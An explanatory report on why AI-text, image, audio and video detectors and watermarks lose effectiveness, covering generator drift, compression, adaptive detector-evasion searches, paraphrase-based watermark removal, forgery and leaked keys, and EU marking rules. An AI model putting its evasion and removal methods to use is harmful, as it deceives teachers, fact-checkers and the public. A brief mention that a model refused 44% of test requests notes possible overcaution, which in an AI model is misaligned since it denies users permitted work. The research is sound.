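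The researchers' own detectors had failed on GPT-5's text when trained only on earlier models, yet Pangram detected it more easily than any other model's. This is probably because Pangram 3.3.2 came out in May 2026, nine months after GPT-5 and three months before Muse-Glimmer. But timing cannot explain everything, since the miss rate had no significant relationship with release date across all 23 versions.

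*Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) found that when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Pangram recognised only 34% of the abstracts the model wrote as AI-written or AI-assisted, although it was nearly perfect on older models. Users were exposed for about two months, until version 3.3.2 of Pangram greatly improved its performance. Pangram had reported a true positive rate of 99.5% on GPT-5.4 at the time. Ren and colleagues could not explain the difference, but suggested that text length or their choice of prompt might be responsible. A vendor's test can be accurate for the texts it covers and still miss a failure on the texts a particular customer receives.

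Pangram has since moved to version 4. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that this version flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period, but caught only 71% of the AI text in non-English samples. The table lists these results with the other tests of Pangram.

| Pangram version | AI text tested | Share caught | Human texts flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 version | Passages in six genres by four models | 97.3–98.7% | 0 of 1,992 | Jabarian and Imas |
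| Before 3.3.2 | Abstracts by GPT-5.4 | 34% | Not reported for this test | Ren and colleagues |
| 3.3.2 | Abstracts rewritten by 23 model versions | 20.2–93.5%, by version | 1 of 5,000 | Nakajima and Mizuno |
| 4 | Non-English texts | 71% | 2 of 20,100 | *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* |
| 4.1 | Fully AI-written documents from public benchmarks | 96.7% | 0 of 9,687 | Desai and colleagues |

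In all of these tests Pangram hardly ever flagged human writing, while the share of AI text it caught varied enormously.

### Frontier models as detectors

General-purpose models have recently become as good as specialised products at detecting AI-written text. Desai and colleagues gave leading models one document at a time, without examples or web search, and asked them to judge who had written the prose and who had supplied the ideas. On 36,427 documents from 24 public benchmarks, Gemini 4 Carbon and the specialised detector Pangram 4.1 both identified 97% of fully AI-written text, with similar, very low false positive rates. General-purpose models can also be cheaper. GPT-6.1 Sol was almost as accurate and cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram at its standard price.

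This ability has grown with general capability. On the smaller sample, GPT-4o judged the prose with 55% accuracy, GPT-5.2 (from December 2025) with 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 with 94%. Across 61 models, an index of general capability correlated at 0.94 with the share of documents for which a model judged both the prose and the ideas correctly. If this continues, each new generation of models will include better detectors, even if no one trains them for detection.

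However, all the models were tested on the same documents, so the trend does not show that detectors are gaining on the generators released alongside them. Desai and colleagues also ran some tests on newer text. On 200 stories that appeared after the detectors' training data ended, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. On 1,000 news articles published after every tested model's release, the models' labels matched Pangram's 93–98% of the time. The news test is weaker evidence because nobody knows for certain whether a person or an AI wrote each article, and Pangram and the models could be making the same mistakes.

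A Pangram Labs employee co-wrote the study, and the company gave the team free credits. That is a reason for caution about Pangram's scores, but less so about the main finding that customers could replace the product with something cheaper. In September 2026, the AI-testing company Vals AI had also found two frontier models competitive with commercial detectors.

The models were weakest on the category "human ideas in AI prose", which covers any human text that a model has written up, rewritten or polished. The three best models classified the prose as AI-written in only 81–83% of these documents. Counting these documents as AI text lowers Carbon's TPR from 97% to 92%. Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on this category because it defines the category differently from the benchmarks. The benchmarks include every text that has passed through a model, even a set in which the lightest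 edits changed a median of 2% of the words, whereas Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only once the editing reaches a certain level.

### How both studies can be right

Nakajima and Mizuno found that Pangram missed up to 80% of a model's rewrites, while Desai and colleagues found that it missed about 3% of AI text. The most important difference is that Nakajima and Mizuno tested scientists' abstracts that a model had rewritten, which are human ideas in AI prose. Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on that category, so the frontier models' 81–83% is a fairer comparison for the abstracts than the headline 97%.

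The abstracts were also much shorter than the benchmark documents, because the prompt limited them to 250 words. Pangram had also been updated, from version 3.3.2 to 4.1. Finally, a separate figure for each generator reveals failures that an average over many generators hides. Averaging cannot explain the whole difference, though, since Pangram still missed about 32% of the abstracts across all 23 model versions. Running version 4.1 on the same abstracts would show how much of the remaining difference is due to the update.

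A teacher worried about essays that students generate in full can take some confidence from the 97% result. A journal checking whether authors used a model to rewrite their abstracts should expect a lower rate that changes when authors adopt a new model.

### Edited and disguised text

Detection also becomes harder as the model contributes less to the text. In a smaller experiment with 500 abstracts, Nakajima and Mizuno replaced their usual instructions with a request to improve clarity and coherence. Detectors trained on the same model version they were tested on had a median TPR of 75.9%, down from 97.3% for the usual rewrites at the same scale. Nobody was trying to fool these detectors, and they were already up to date, so retraining on the latest model would not close the gap.

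Content that survives from the human draft can also mislead a detector. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes reasoned that a text must predate AI writing because it mentioned an early date. On AI prose that expressed human ideas, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35% when it reasoned this way. Some vendors exclude hard cases. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), the documentation for Pangram 4.1 places AI translations outside the product's scope, so forecasters should specify whether a forecast about the product covers them.

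Detectors vary widely in how well they catch AI text that has been deliberately disguised. Jabarian and Imas ran every AI text in their audit through StealthGPT, a commercial tool that rewrites AI text to seem human-written. Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer passages. OriginalityAI missed about 5% of the longer texts and up to 21% of some shorter ones, and GPTZero missed around half or more in most categories. A ready-made tool like this is a mild test, because it isn't aimed at a particular detector and detector vendors can buy it and train on its output.

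An adaptive attacker is far more dangerous. Ren and colleagues built an automated search that saw a detector's verdicts and revised its approach in response. Pangram caught 96% of ordinary AI abstracts but only 27% of the disguised ones. The researchers then simulated a contest with their own detector, retraining it before each new round on all the disguised text found so far. The attacker needed more attempts in later rounds but still succeeded, because it could always respond to the latest version. In the last round, the retrained detector caught 49% of the AI text.

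Ren and colleagues propose a detector that adapts after the attacker has acted. It compares a batch of new text of unknown authorship with a collection known to be human, and learns to recognise whatever in the batch differs from that collection. Texts disguised in the same way tend to resemble one another, so they stand out as a group even if each looks human alone. In the final round, this method caught 99% of the AI text. However, the reported accuracy implies that both it and the ordinary detector wrongly flagged about 10% of human sentences, which is far too many to justify accusing individuals. The method also needs a large batch containing many similar texts, which a publisher or social media platform may have but a teacher with one suspicious essay does not.

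### Drift in human writing

Human writing also changes over time, but measuring how this affects detectors' current false positive rate requires recent text that is certainly human-written. Ren and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating a scenario in which chatbots had arrived a decade earlier. They trained detectors on scientific abstracts from 2010 and tested them on abstracts from each year up to 2020, all of which can safely be assumed to be human-written.

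The share of human sentences that a supervised detector wrongly flagged as AI-written rose from 14.1% in 2010 to 26.6% in 2020. Estimates from a widely used statistical method for measuring how much of a collection is AI-written also rose, from 2.3% of sentences in 2010 to 15.1% in 2020, although the true share was close to zero. The detector was small and judged single sentences, which explains its high starting error and makes its error rates a poor guide to those of commercial products. The increase is more informative because it shows that ordinary changes in scientific English over ten years were enough to make a detector trained on older text flag more human writing as AI-written.

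Commercial detectors may have avoided most of this degradation so far. For abstracts from 2025, Pangram 3.3.2's estimate of AI use was close to the adaptive method's, whereas the study's own supervised detectors, trained on text from 2020, estimated an increase more than three times as large. But much of the evidence for Pangram's very low false positive rate comes from old writing, because the human passages in Jabarian and Imas's audit predate 2020 and the PNAS abstracts end in 2018. There is one hint that false positive rates are higher on recent text. Desai and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 new articles that Pangram had labelled human, compared with 0.01% of the verified human documents. Some of those articles may have been AI-written, though, so the difference could come from Pangram missing AI text rather than Carbon flagging human text.

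Correcting for this kind of drift is harder than updating a detector for a new generator, because a vendor can produce thousands of samples from a new model within hours, while verified human writing is expensive to obtain. Ren and colleagues expect companies to pay for such writing, but warn that people write differently when they are paid and supervised. Their adaptive method is a partial alternative. One version started from known AI text and learned current human style from unlabelled submissions. The share of human sentences it wrongly flagged stayed at about 10% from 2010 to 2020, but it was less good at catching AI text.

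## How detectors of AI-made images, audio and video have degraded

Detectors of AI-made images, audio and video often fail in the same way as text detectors, missing the output of newer generators while their false positive rate barely changes. Ordinary compression and resizing can also erase the traces these detectors rely on, a weakness text detectors lack because copying a text doesn't change its words.

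### What the detectors pick up

Some detectors look for things a camera could not have recorded, such as inconsistent shadows or a face that never blinks. Developers of generators can also notice and correct these errors. Most detectors instead rely on traces too faint to see. For example, many generators build a small image and enlarge it in stages, which leaves a weak repeating pattern across the pixels.

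Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022), in *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models*, averaged the noise in 1,000 images from each of several generators to look for patterns that each generator leaves. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which use one network to make images and another to try to spot the fakes, all left strong patterns in the study. Among diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step, some left patterns as strong as a GAN's, but DALL-E 2 and a model called ADM left much weaker ones.

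These differences determine which generators a detector can handle. A detector trained only on images from Latent Diffusion was 99.7% accurate on Stable Diffusion, which leaves very similar traces, but did no better than guessing on DALL-E 2. Such a detector can therefore keep working while new generators reuse the same components, and fail as soon as a developer switches to different ones.

### The blinking cue

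*In Ictu Oculi* (Li, Chang and Lyu, June 2018) proposed an early detector for deepfakes, videos in which software replaces one person's face with another's. A resting adult blinks about 17 times a minute, but early deepfakes seldom blinked because the software learned faces from photographs, and few published photographs show people with closed eyes. The researchers trained a network to track whether each eye was open and tested it on 49 deepfakes they had made. The reported score of 0.99 is for telling open eyes from closed ones, which is easier than telling fake videos from real ones.

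Lyu, in *detecting deepfake videos in the blink of an eye*, reported a detection rate of over 95% but warned that forgers could add blinking by training on video or on pictures of closed eyes. A few weeks after posting a draft of the paper, the team received anonymous emails with links to deepfakes that blinked more normally, according to a news story quoted in *Detecting Fake Videos* (Schneier, 2018).

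Blinking had limits as a cue even before forgers responded. Li and colleagues note that people blink much less while reading, and many politicians are reading when they are filmed. If blinks came at random at 4.5 a minute, about one in ten genuine 30-second clips would contain none.

### A detector that outlived one family of generators

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, built a detector that kept working on new generators for a while. They trained it on 720,000 images, half real and half from a single GAN, ProGAN, and blurred or compressed some of them so that it would learn traces that survive such changes. It worked well on most of the other generators they tried. Its average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks fakes above real images, was 99.1% on StyleGAN2, which appeared after they had written the paper.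 Chance was 50%.

The detector did not generalise to diffusion models. *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) found that it caught 59–63% of images from two other GANs but only 3–5% of images from two diffusion models and an early version of DALL-E. It wrongly flagged no more than 1.4% of real images in any of these tests. Ojha and colleagues concluded that it had learned to recognise the traces of GANs and treated everything else as real.

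A new threshold is enough to fix some failures of this kind. Corvi and colleagues combined two versions of a later detector, one trained on ProGAN and the other on Latent Diffusion, and recalibrated the scores for each generator using two real and two AI images. Average accuracy rose from 64.5% to 87.8%. Accuracy on DALL-E 2 reached only 66.9%, because recalibration cannot help much when a detector has not learned to recognize the traces a generator leaves.

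### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

Facebook and its partners ran a public competition from December 2019 to March 2020 to find better detectors of deepfake videos. The 2,114 participants trained their models on 115,000 videos made with paid actors, and could check their progress on a public test set, where the best model was 82.56% accurate. Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports that the winning model was 65.18% accurate on a hidden set of 10,000 videos. The winner had ranked fourth on the public set, and the model that came second on the hidden set had ranked 37th. According to *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020), about 40% of submissions did worse on the hidden set than a program that gave every video a 50% chance of being fake.

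The models had no time to become outdated between the two tests. The hidden set was harder because it included videos from the internet and additional distortions, and some participants had probably tuned their models to the public leaderboard. The organisers of a 2026 competition limited such tuning by releasing the public test set only 24 hours before the deadline and allowing one submission. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026) reports no major changes in ranking on its hidden set. Rankings can stay the same even if every model does worse, so this is not evidence that detectors now handle new fakes better.

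### Misinformation images from 2023 to 2025

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) measures detectors' decline over time using images that people had posted online. The images came from Community Notes, a system through which users of the social network X add corrections to misleading posts. The researchers collected 10,866 AI-generated images from 2023 to 2025 and, for each year, an equal number of real images that had appeared with misleading captions. They ran six detectors on all the images without further training and grouped the results by half-year. Three were specialised image detectors (SPAI, RINE and BFree), and three were general-purpose models asked to label each image as AI or real.

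The TPR of all six fell by roughly 16 to 36 percentage points, while the FPR stayed within a narrow range. The table shows two of the specialised detectors and two of the general-purpose models.

| Detector | TPR, early 2023 | TPR, late 2025 | FPR, whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | 74.69% | 39.34% | 30.54% |
| BFree | 70.66% | 41.73% | 27.81% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.15% | 62.22% | 31.00% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 61.12% | 45.67% | 21.16% |

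These false positive rates were steady but very high. RINE's accuracy fell from 74.16% to 54.04% by the second half of 2025. If that half-year had equal numbers of AI and real images, this accuracy implies an FPR of about 31%. RINE flagged 39% of AI images in the same period, so a flag was very weak evidence that an image was AI-made.

Chrysidis and colleagues attribute the decline to new generators, whose images lack the cues that the specialised detectors learned and were made after the general-purpose models were trained. Labelling errors could also have contributed, since the researchers labelled the images with keywords and an AI model, and a manual check agreed with 91% of the "AI-generated" labels. But mislabelled photographs alone could explain RINE's fall only if about four in five of the "AI" images from late 2025 were real. Some of the older images may also have been in the general-purpose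 models' training data, which would have inflated those models' early scores. The collection contains only fakes that somebody noticed, so the detectors might do even worse on fakes that nobody noticed.

With a steady FPR, complaints from wrongly flagged users would not alert an operator to this decline. Growth in the number of AI images can also hide it. The collection has 1,524 AI images from 2023 and 5,520 from 2025. RINE would catch about 1,140 of the 2023 images at its early 2023 rate, and about 2,170 of the 2025 images at its late 2025 rate. The operator would see correct flags nearly double, while missed fakes rose from about 390 to 3,350. An operator can see the decline only by regularly testing the detector on images known to come from current generators.

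### Laboratory tests and real deepfakes

Detectors that look nearly perfect in the laboratory can be close to useless on deepfakes in circulation. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that users of social media and TrueMedia.org, a free checking service, had flagged as suspicious in 2024. The AUROC of open-source detectors was on average 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images on this collection than on the data their developers had used to test them. The researchers then retrained each detector on 60% of the collection and tested it on the rest. The table shows the detector that did best in each medium after retraining.

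| Detector | AUROC on original test data | AUROC on 2024 deepfakes | AUROC after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT (video) | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| P3 (audio) | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| NPR (images) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

New generators explain only part of the gap. Two video detectors were on average 21.3% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, and retraining narrowed this difference to 5.4%. When the forger had altered something other than a face, accuracy was still about 35% lower than on other videos after retraining. Background music also made audio fakes harder to catch. The collection was also difficult by design, because people mostly submitted material they could not judge themselves.

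Commercial products did better, with the best reaching 78% accuracy on video, 82% on images and 89% on audio. The audio figure is probably too high, because the researchers relied partly on commercial detectors to label recordings whose origin they could not trace.

Detectors can also fail by raising false alarms. Ojha and colleagues tried to avoid relying on GAN traces by building their detector on CLIP, a general image model not trained to spot fakes. This raised accuracy on diffusion models and DALL-E by about 23 percentage points. But on the 2024 images, the same detector labelled nearly every image fake. A stable false positive rate in one test therefore does not guarantee a stable rate on images from a different source.

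### Current video and voice generators

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, gave nine recent video generators the first frame of real clips showing wars, disasters and other public events, and used them to generate the rest. They tested seven conventional detectors, whose AUROCs on earlier public tests had ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. At a false positive rate of 5%, these caught an average of 2.8% to 7.5% of the fakes, depending on the generator, which is about as many as flagging 5% of videos at random would catch. Wang and colleagues' detector, one of the seven, caught 3.4% of videos from the closed-source generators.

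Fakes are even harder to detect after they have been shared. When Liang and colleagues simulated the processing that a video undergoes as it spreads on social media, the share of fakes caught by models tuned for video detection fell from 46.0% to 1.4%.

Their test was unusually demanding because each fake began with a genuine frame and the detectors were not retrained. Other results show that current AI-generated videos still contain traces that detectors can use. *EA-Swin* (2026) reports that a new detector was 98.7% accurate on generators it had seen in training, including Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2. An older detector, D3, was close to chance on these. Detectors perform less predictably on unfamiliar generators. The detector in *AIGC Video Detection based on the fusion of spatial-frequency-optical flow multimodal features* (2026) was 86% accurate on one source missing from its training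 data but did much worse on Sora, Veo and Jimeng.

Voice detectors show a similar gap. *VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) tested eight existing detectors on speech from ten voice systems, most of them from 2025. The best detector had an equal error rate of 29%, which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses the same share of fakes as it wrongly flags real recordings. Four of the eight had rates of 47% or more, where guessing would give 50%. On unprocessed fakes, the best detector's rate was 26.7%. Converting the fakes to MP3 raised it to 48.4%, while adding white noise lowered it to as little as 17.4%. A detector's result may therefore depend as much on how the audio was processed as on whether it is fake.

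Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, provide a counterexample. Their detector was 94.5% accurate on real speech and fakes from 138 voice systems, almost the same as the 95.5% for the detector in a 2021 study with 13 systems. They trained it on public and internal data, and most of the test fakes came from public collections, so the training data may have included fakes from many of the same systems. The detector was less accurate on two newer kinds of generator, scoring 83.7% on those based on language models and 84.7% on diffusion models.

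Human listeners changed in the opposite way to most detectors. In the same two studies, their accuracy on fakes fell only slightly, from 72.9% in 2021 to 71.2% in 2026, but the share of real recordings they mistook for fakes rose from 27.3% to 35.9%.

### Sudden drops, gradual slides and retraining

Tests on one generator at a time show sudden drops in detection. Wang and colleagues' image detector caught around 60% of images from unfamiliar GANs but under 5% from diffusion models, much as text detectors trained on older models failed abruptly on GPT-5. Detection of images from X declined more steadily, probably because people switch generators at different times. If a detector catches 75% of images from old generators and 20% from new ones, its overall TPR will fall to 39% by the time the new generators supply about 65% of the fakes, even though its performance on each generator has not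 changed. A forecaster with separate figures for each generator can predict this decline from how fast people adopt the new ones, but an overall average does not show how large the next drop will be.

Retraining works for detectors of AI-made images, audio and video, but they have recovered less fully on real deepfakes than text detectors did in Nakajima and Mizuno's laboratory study, where recovery was near-perfect. Retraining cannot restore a trace that compression has removed, so a detector has to learn traces that survive sharing, if there are any. Retraining can also lag behind new generators. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) reports that voice detectors performed 30 times worse on eight unfamiliar speech systems, and that new designs appear monthly while retraining takes months or years. If one new design appeared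 each month and retraining took six months, a detector would already face about six unfamiliar designs when its update arrived.

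## How watermarks fail

A watermark can keep working when new generators appear, because a developer can build the signal into each new model. Watermarks can still fail in other ways: editing dilutes them, attackers remove or copy them, keys can leak, detectors raise false alarms, and many models carry no mark. Several of these failures can be quantified for text watermarks, because the detection test is simple.

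### How a text watermark works

A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word and drawing one at random. A watermark changes only the draw. A secret key and the last few words determine a set of favoured words, which the model picks more often than it otherwise would. The set changes at every step, so no word recurs suspiciously often.

Someone with the key can go through a text and count the favoured words. The test compares this count with what chance would produce:

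z = (G − γT)/√(Tγ(1−γ))

Here G is the number of favoured words, T is the length of the text, and γ is the share of words that would be favoured by chance. Suppose γ is 0.5 and a 200-word passage has 140 favoured words. About 100 would be expected by chance, with a standard deviation of 7.1, so z ≈ 5.7. A detector with a threshold of 4 would flag the passage. Text without the watermark would exceed that threshold about once in 32,000 times, if its words behave like independent coin tosses.

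Now suppose an editor replaces half of the words with ones that are favoured only as often as chance predicts. On average, 70 of the surviving words and 50 of the new ones are favoured, so z falls to about 2.8. Allowing for random variation, the detector would catch about 96% of untouched passages but only about 10% of half-replaced ones.

A longer text can make up for the loss, because z grows with the square root of length. Halving the share of marked words quadruples the length required:

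| Share of marked words left | Average z for 200 words | Words needed for an average z of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.7 | 100 |
| 75% | 4.2 | 178 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 400 |
| 25% | 1.4 | 1,600 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 10,000 |

*Assumes that 70% of marked words and 50% of other words are favoured.*

These figures overstate how well the watermark survives editing. The favoured set for each word depends on the words before it, so changing one word can also spoil the test for the words after it.

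Google has used its own version, SynthID-Text, in Gemini since 2024. It chooses words by a tournament, which *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes. In a simplified tournament with one round, the model draws two candidates, the key gives each a score of 0 or 1, and the higher score wins. If the candidates are different words, the winner scores 1 three times out of four. If the model draws the same word twice, that word scores 1 half the time. A model that draws the same word twice in 20% of cases would therefore produce 70% favoured words, as in the example.

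Watermarks are much weaker in predictable text. If the model drew the same word twice 90% of the time, as it might in computer code, only 52.5% of words would be favoured, and reaching an average z of 4 would take about 6,400 words instead of 100. The real system gets more evidence from each word by using many rounds, 30 in the default configuration that *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) tested. Even so, when Nemecek and colleagues ran the open-source version on two public models, detection on code was close to chance.

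### Editing and translation

Rewording a text replaces many of the model's word choices, and translating it replaces nearly all of them. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) reports that SynthID-Text detected 99.9% of unaltered watermarked texts at a false positive rate of 1%. Automatic paraphrasing cut this to 35.1%, and translation cut it to under 2%. Allowing a false positive rate of 5% raised detection of translated texts only to 5.1–5.7%, about what flagging texts at random would achieve.

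Detection could recover if the paraphrased texts were longer, but probably not if the translated ones were. If the scores behave like z in the simple test, paraphrased texts would have to be about three and a half times as long for the TPR to reach 90%. By the same calculation, translated texts would have to be several hundred times as long, and they may retain no signal at all, in which case no length would be enough.

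Other tests give different figures. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), paraphrasing removed the SynthID watermark from 58 of the 59 texts in which the detector had found it. The same paper cites a 2025 test in which the detector identified 49.8% of watermarked texts after paraphrasing and 23.2% after translation. Results can depend on how heavily the software rewrites the text, the text's length and the detection threshold, so a robustness figure means little without these details.

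Image watermarks survive ordinary handling better. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, SynthID usually survives rescaling, recolouring and compression, though many alterations in a row may destroy it.

### Deliberate removal

The impossibility theorem does not quantify how hard it is to remove a watermark, but for text it looks easy. Goedecke (2026), a software engineer, argues in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* that anyone can have a model that doesn't watermark its output reword the text, and that even a fairly weak model will do. The paraphrasing results support his argument for present systems. They also suggest that the low success rates of the random-change attacks in *Sandcastles in the Storm* overstate how hard removal is.

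Specialised tools make removal even cheaper. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) describes work by Diaa and colleagues, who trained rewriting models that evaded every text watermark they tested with negligible loss of quality. The models also evaded watermarks they had not been trained on. Most of the expense is in building such a tool, so the cost to later users could fall abruptly if someone released a working one.

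A watermark-removal tool's popularity is poor evidence that it works. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude's text would carry a watermark. Within a week, a program on the code-sharing site GitHub that was advertised as removing the watermark had more than 10,000 stars, or bookmarks. Nemecek and colleagues found no published evidence that it worked, and users could not check directly because the public had no detector for Claude's watermark.

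For images, *MarkNull* (2026) reports that SynthID withstood simple alterations of 20 images but failed against more advanced removal methods. The sample is small, and the researchers checked for the mark by asking the Gemini chatbot, whose answers journalists have found unreliable. Some of the apparent removals could therefore have been errors in the check.

### Forgery and leaked keys

A forger adds a model's watermark to something the model did not produce, for example to discredit a genuine document. A detector's average false positive rate does not measure this risk, because the forger chooses which items to target.

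United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* cites 2024 research from ETH Zurich in which attackers used a model's answers to learn to forge its watermark more than 80% of the time, for under $50. This figure does not directly apply to SynthID-Text. According to *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, the attack targeted a scheme that raises the probabilities of favoured words. SynthID-Text can instead run in a form that leaves the probabilities for any single answer unchanged and alters only the source of the randomness. Pang and colleagues showed in 2024 that attackers can forge watermarks of this kind too, but their attack needed a detector that returned a score for each sentence.

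A public text detector therefore helps attackers as well as fact-checkers. Goedecke points out that it would also let people keep changing a text until the detector no longer flagged it. Restricting access reduces both risks but leaves most people who receive a suspicious text unable to check it.

A leaked key would be worse, since anyone who had it could forge marks and check whether their attempts to remove marks had worked. The developer could switch to a new key, but only for new text. To recognise older text, the detector would have to keep testing for the old key, and it could not tell genuine old marks from forgeries made after the leak.

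Each extra key also makes it more likely that an unwatermarked text will be flagged. With a threshold of 4, testing for 100 keys would raise the false positive rate from about 1 in 32,000 to about 1 in 320. Raising the threshold to 5 would undo this, but a watermarked text would then need 56% more words to reach it. Detection may therefore become a little less sensitive with each key change.

### False alarms

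Actual false positive rates can be far higher than the formula suggests. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* measured an FPR of 5.4% for SynthID-Text, about what a threshold of 1.6 would produce in the simple test. One false positive was a standard sentence for typing practice. The detector also returned "uncertain" for 80% of texts. These results are hard to reconcile with the 99.9% TPR at a 1% FPR in the other study, and they show how much a detector's performance depends on calibration. Neither Google nor Anthropic has published the calibration for its deployed text watermark.

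The software around a detector can fail even when the watermark is intact. According to the EBU guide, Google's dedicated SynthID dashboard was open only to early testers and journalists until October 2026, and everyone else had to ask Gemini. Gemini gave The Intercept (2026) contradictory verdicts on a doctored photograph that the White House had posted. The fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) then found a repeatable pattern of errors when it submitted several files in one chat. After an unmarked image, for instance, Gemini failed to find the watermark in a video that certainly had one. Lead Stories suspected that the chatbot was confusing the results. If so, the fault is in the interface and could be fixed.

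Two weeks after Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that the detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google updated the tool after the investigation.

Five images are too few to establish an error rate, and a politician may not know whether a phone or a member of staff used AI to retouch a picture. But Google's decision to change the tool suggests that the tool was at least part of the problem. The case matters because a positive result was supposed to be more dependable than a negative one, and fact-checkers use it as proof. Full Fact itself has cited a SynthID watermark as evidence that a video was fake.

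A correct detection can also mislead readers about who wrote a text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that a press release that a person drafted and Claude tidied up could carry the mark. Anthropic accepts that its test cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. When Claude translates a human's article, the whole translation carries the mark because Claude chose every word. An article Claude wrote can lose the mark if it is translated by a model that doesn't watermark its output.

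### Models without a mark

The European Commission lists 95 organisations that have signed the part of its code of practice on marking AI content, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Anthropic. DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI are not on the list. The law applies to them in the EU whether or not they sign, but it is harder to enforce for models that people download. Text watermarks such as SynthID-Text are applied as the model picks each word, and anyone running a model on their own computer controls that step and can leave the watermark out.

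Watermark coverage has grown quickly. Every Claude model launched since 2 August 2026 has carried a text watermark from the start, and users cannot turn it off. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 marked models, many of them older. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words.

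As more models watermark their output, casual removal should also become harder. A student who asks another such model to reword an essay may only replace one watermark with another. The teacher would then need access to the second company's detector, since each company's key works only on its own watermark.

### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, whose obligations took effect on 2 August 2026, requires developers to make AI-generated text, images, audio and video detectable by machine. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The Commission published the accompanying code on 10 June, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. About 190 organisations had signed some part of it by the end of July. The code is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to show compliance.

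The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) asks for two kinds of mark on images, audio and video: a watermark and signed metadata, a record attached to the file. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is enough, and very short texts are exempt. Several provisions bear on how a watermark ages:

| Subject | What signatories must do | What the code leaves open |
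|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Measure error rates on content of varied length and type | No maximum error rate |
| Robustness | Withstand common changes and assess resistance to removal and copying, where feasible | No minimum performance after an attack |
| Testing | Test before release and "regularly thereafter" | No interval; outside testers are optional |
| Updates | Correct substantiated shortcomings; replace a retired detector with one at least as good that also reads old marks | No level of performance that triggers replacement |

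The robustness provision counts paraphrasing and repeated translation among "typical processing operations". A text watermark that drops to 35% after one paraphrase and to chance after translation does not meet that standard in the ordinary sense. It may still comply, because the code requires only what is feasible and lets signatories restrict their text detectors to verified experts until better ones are available. Compliance is therefore weak evidence that a watermark survives a particular kind of editing.

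The rule on old marks is sensible, since a photograph may become important years after it was made. But it means that a developer who changes keys after a leak must keep supporting a mark that others can forge.

Anthropic, which uses a version of SynthID-Text, says in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that the mark is weak in short passages, factual statements, code and lightly proofread text. It expects the mark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. Anthropic still limits access to the detector to some businesses and to approved users such as regulators, researchers, journalists and educational organisations.

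Outsiders can do little to check these statements. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried a published method for recognising a watermark without the key. The method worked on a local model with SynthID-Text, but in ten configurations it never detected a watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic lists as marked. One possible reason, found in the tests on the local model, is that a small change in how the software treats words from the user's prompt can hide an active watermark from the method.

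A redesigned test found a strong pattern in Fable that was missing from two Claude models that had no watermark at the time. This was still inconclusive, partly because Fable had refused 44% of the requests and the refusals were unevenly spread. Desyatirikov also found an equally strong pattern in an unmarked model from another developer. Stronger evidence came when Anthropic later added watermarks to the two comparison models and one of them acquired the same pattern. Fable probably has a watermark, but a method that has difficulty detecting a watermark cannot track whether it is gradually weakening. To track that, outside testers would need samples from each new model and regular access to the detector's scores.

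### Careless users and false confidence

Watermarks still work against people who don't try to remove them, even when removal is easy. In July 2026, a picture that seemed to show the US senator Mitch McConnell in distress in a hospital bed spread on Reddit and X. The fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID mark in the picture. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* notes that the mark had survived screenshots on several platforms. Whoever made the picture had apparently used a mainstream tool without trying to remove the mark, and many other hoaxers will probably do the same.

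The danger is that people will trust content because a detector found nothing. Ziv (2026) argues in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* that such tools may leave the public worse off by creating false confidence in content that seems genuine. United Nations University adds that a professor or employer acting on a result is unlikely to have read the developer's list of limitations.

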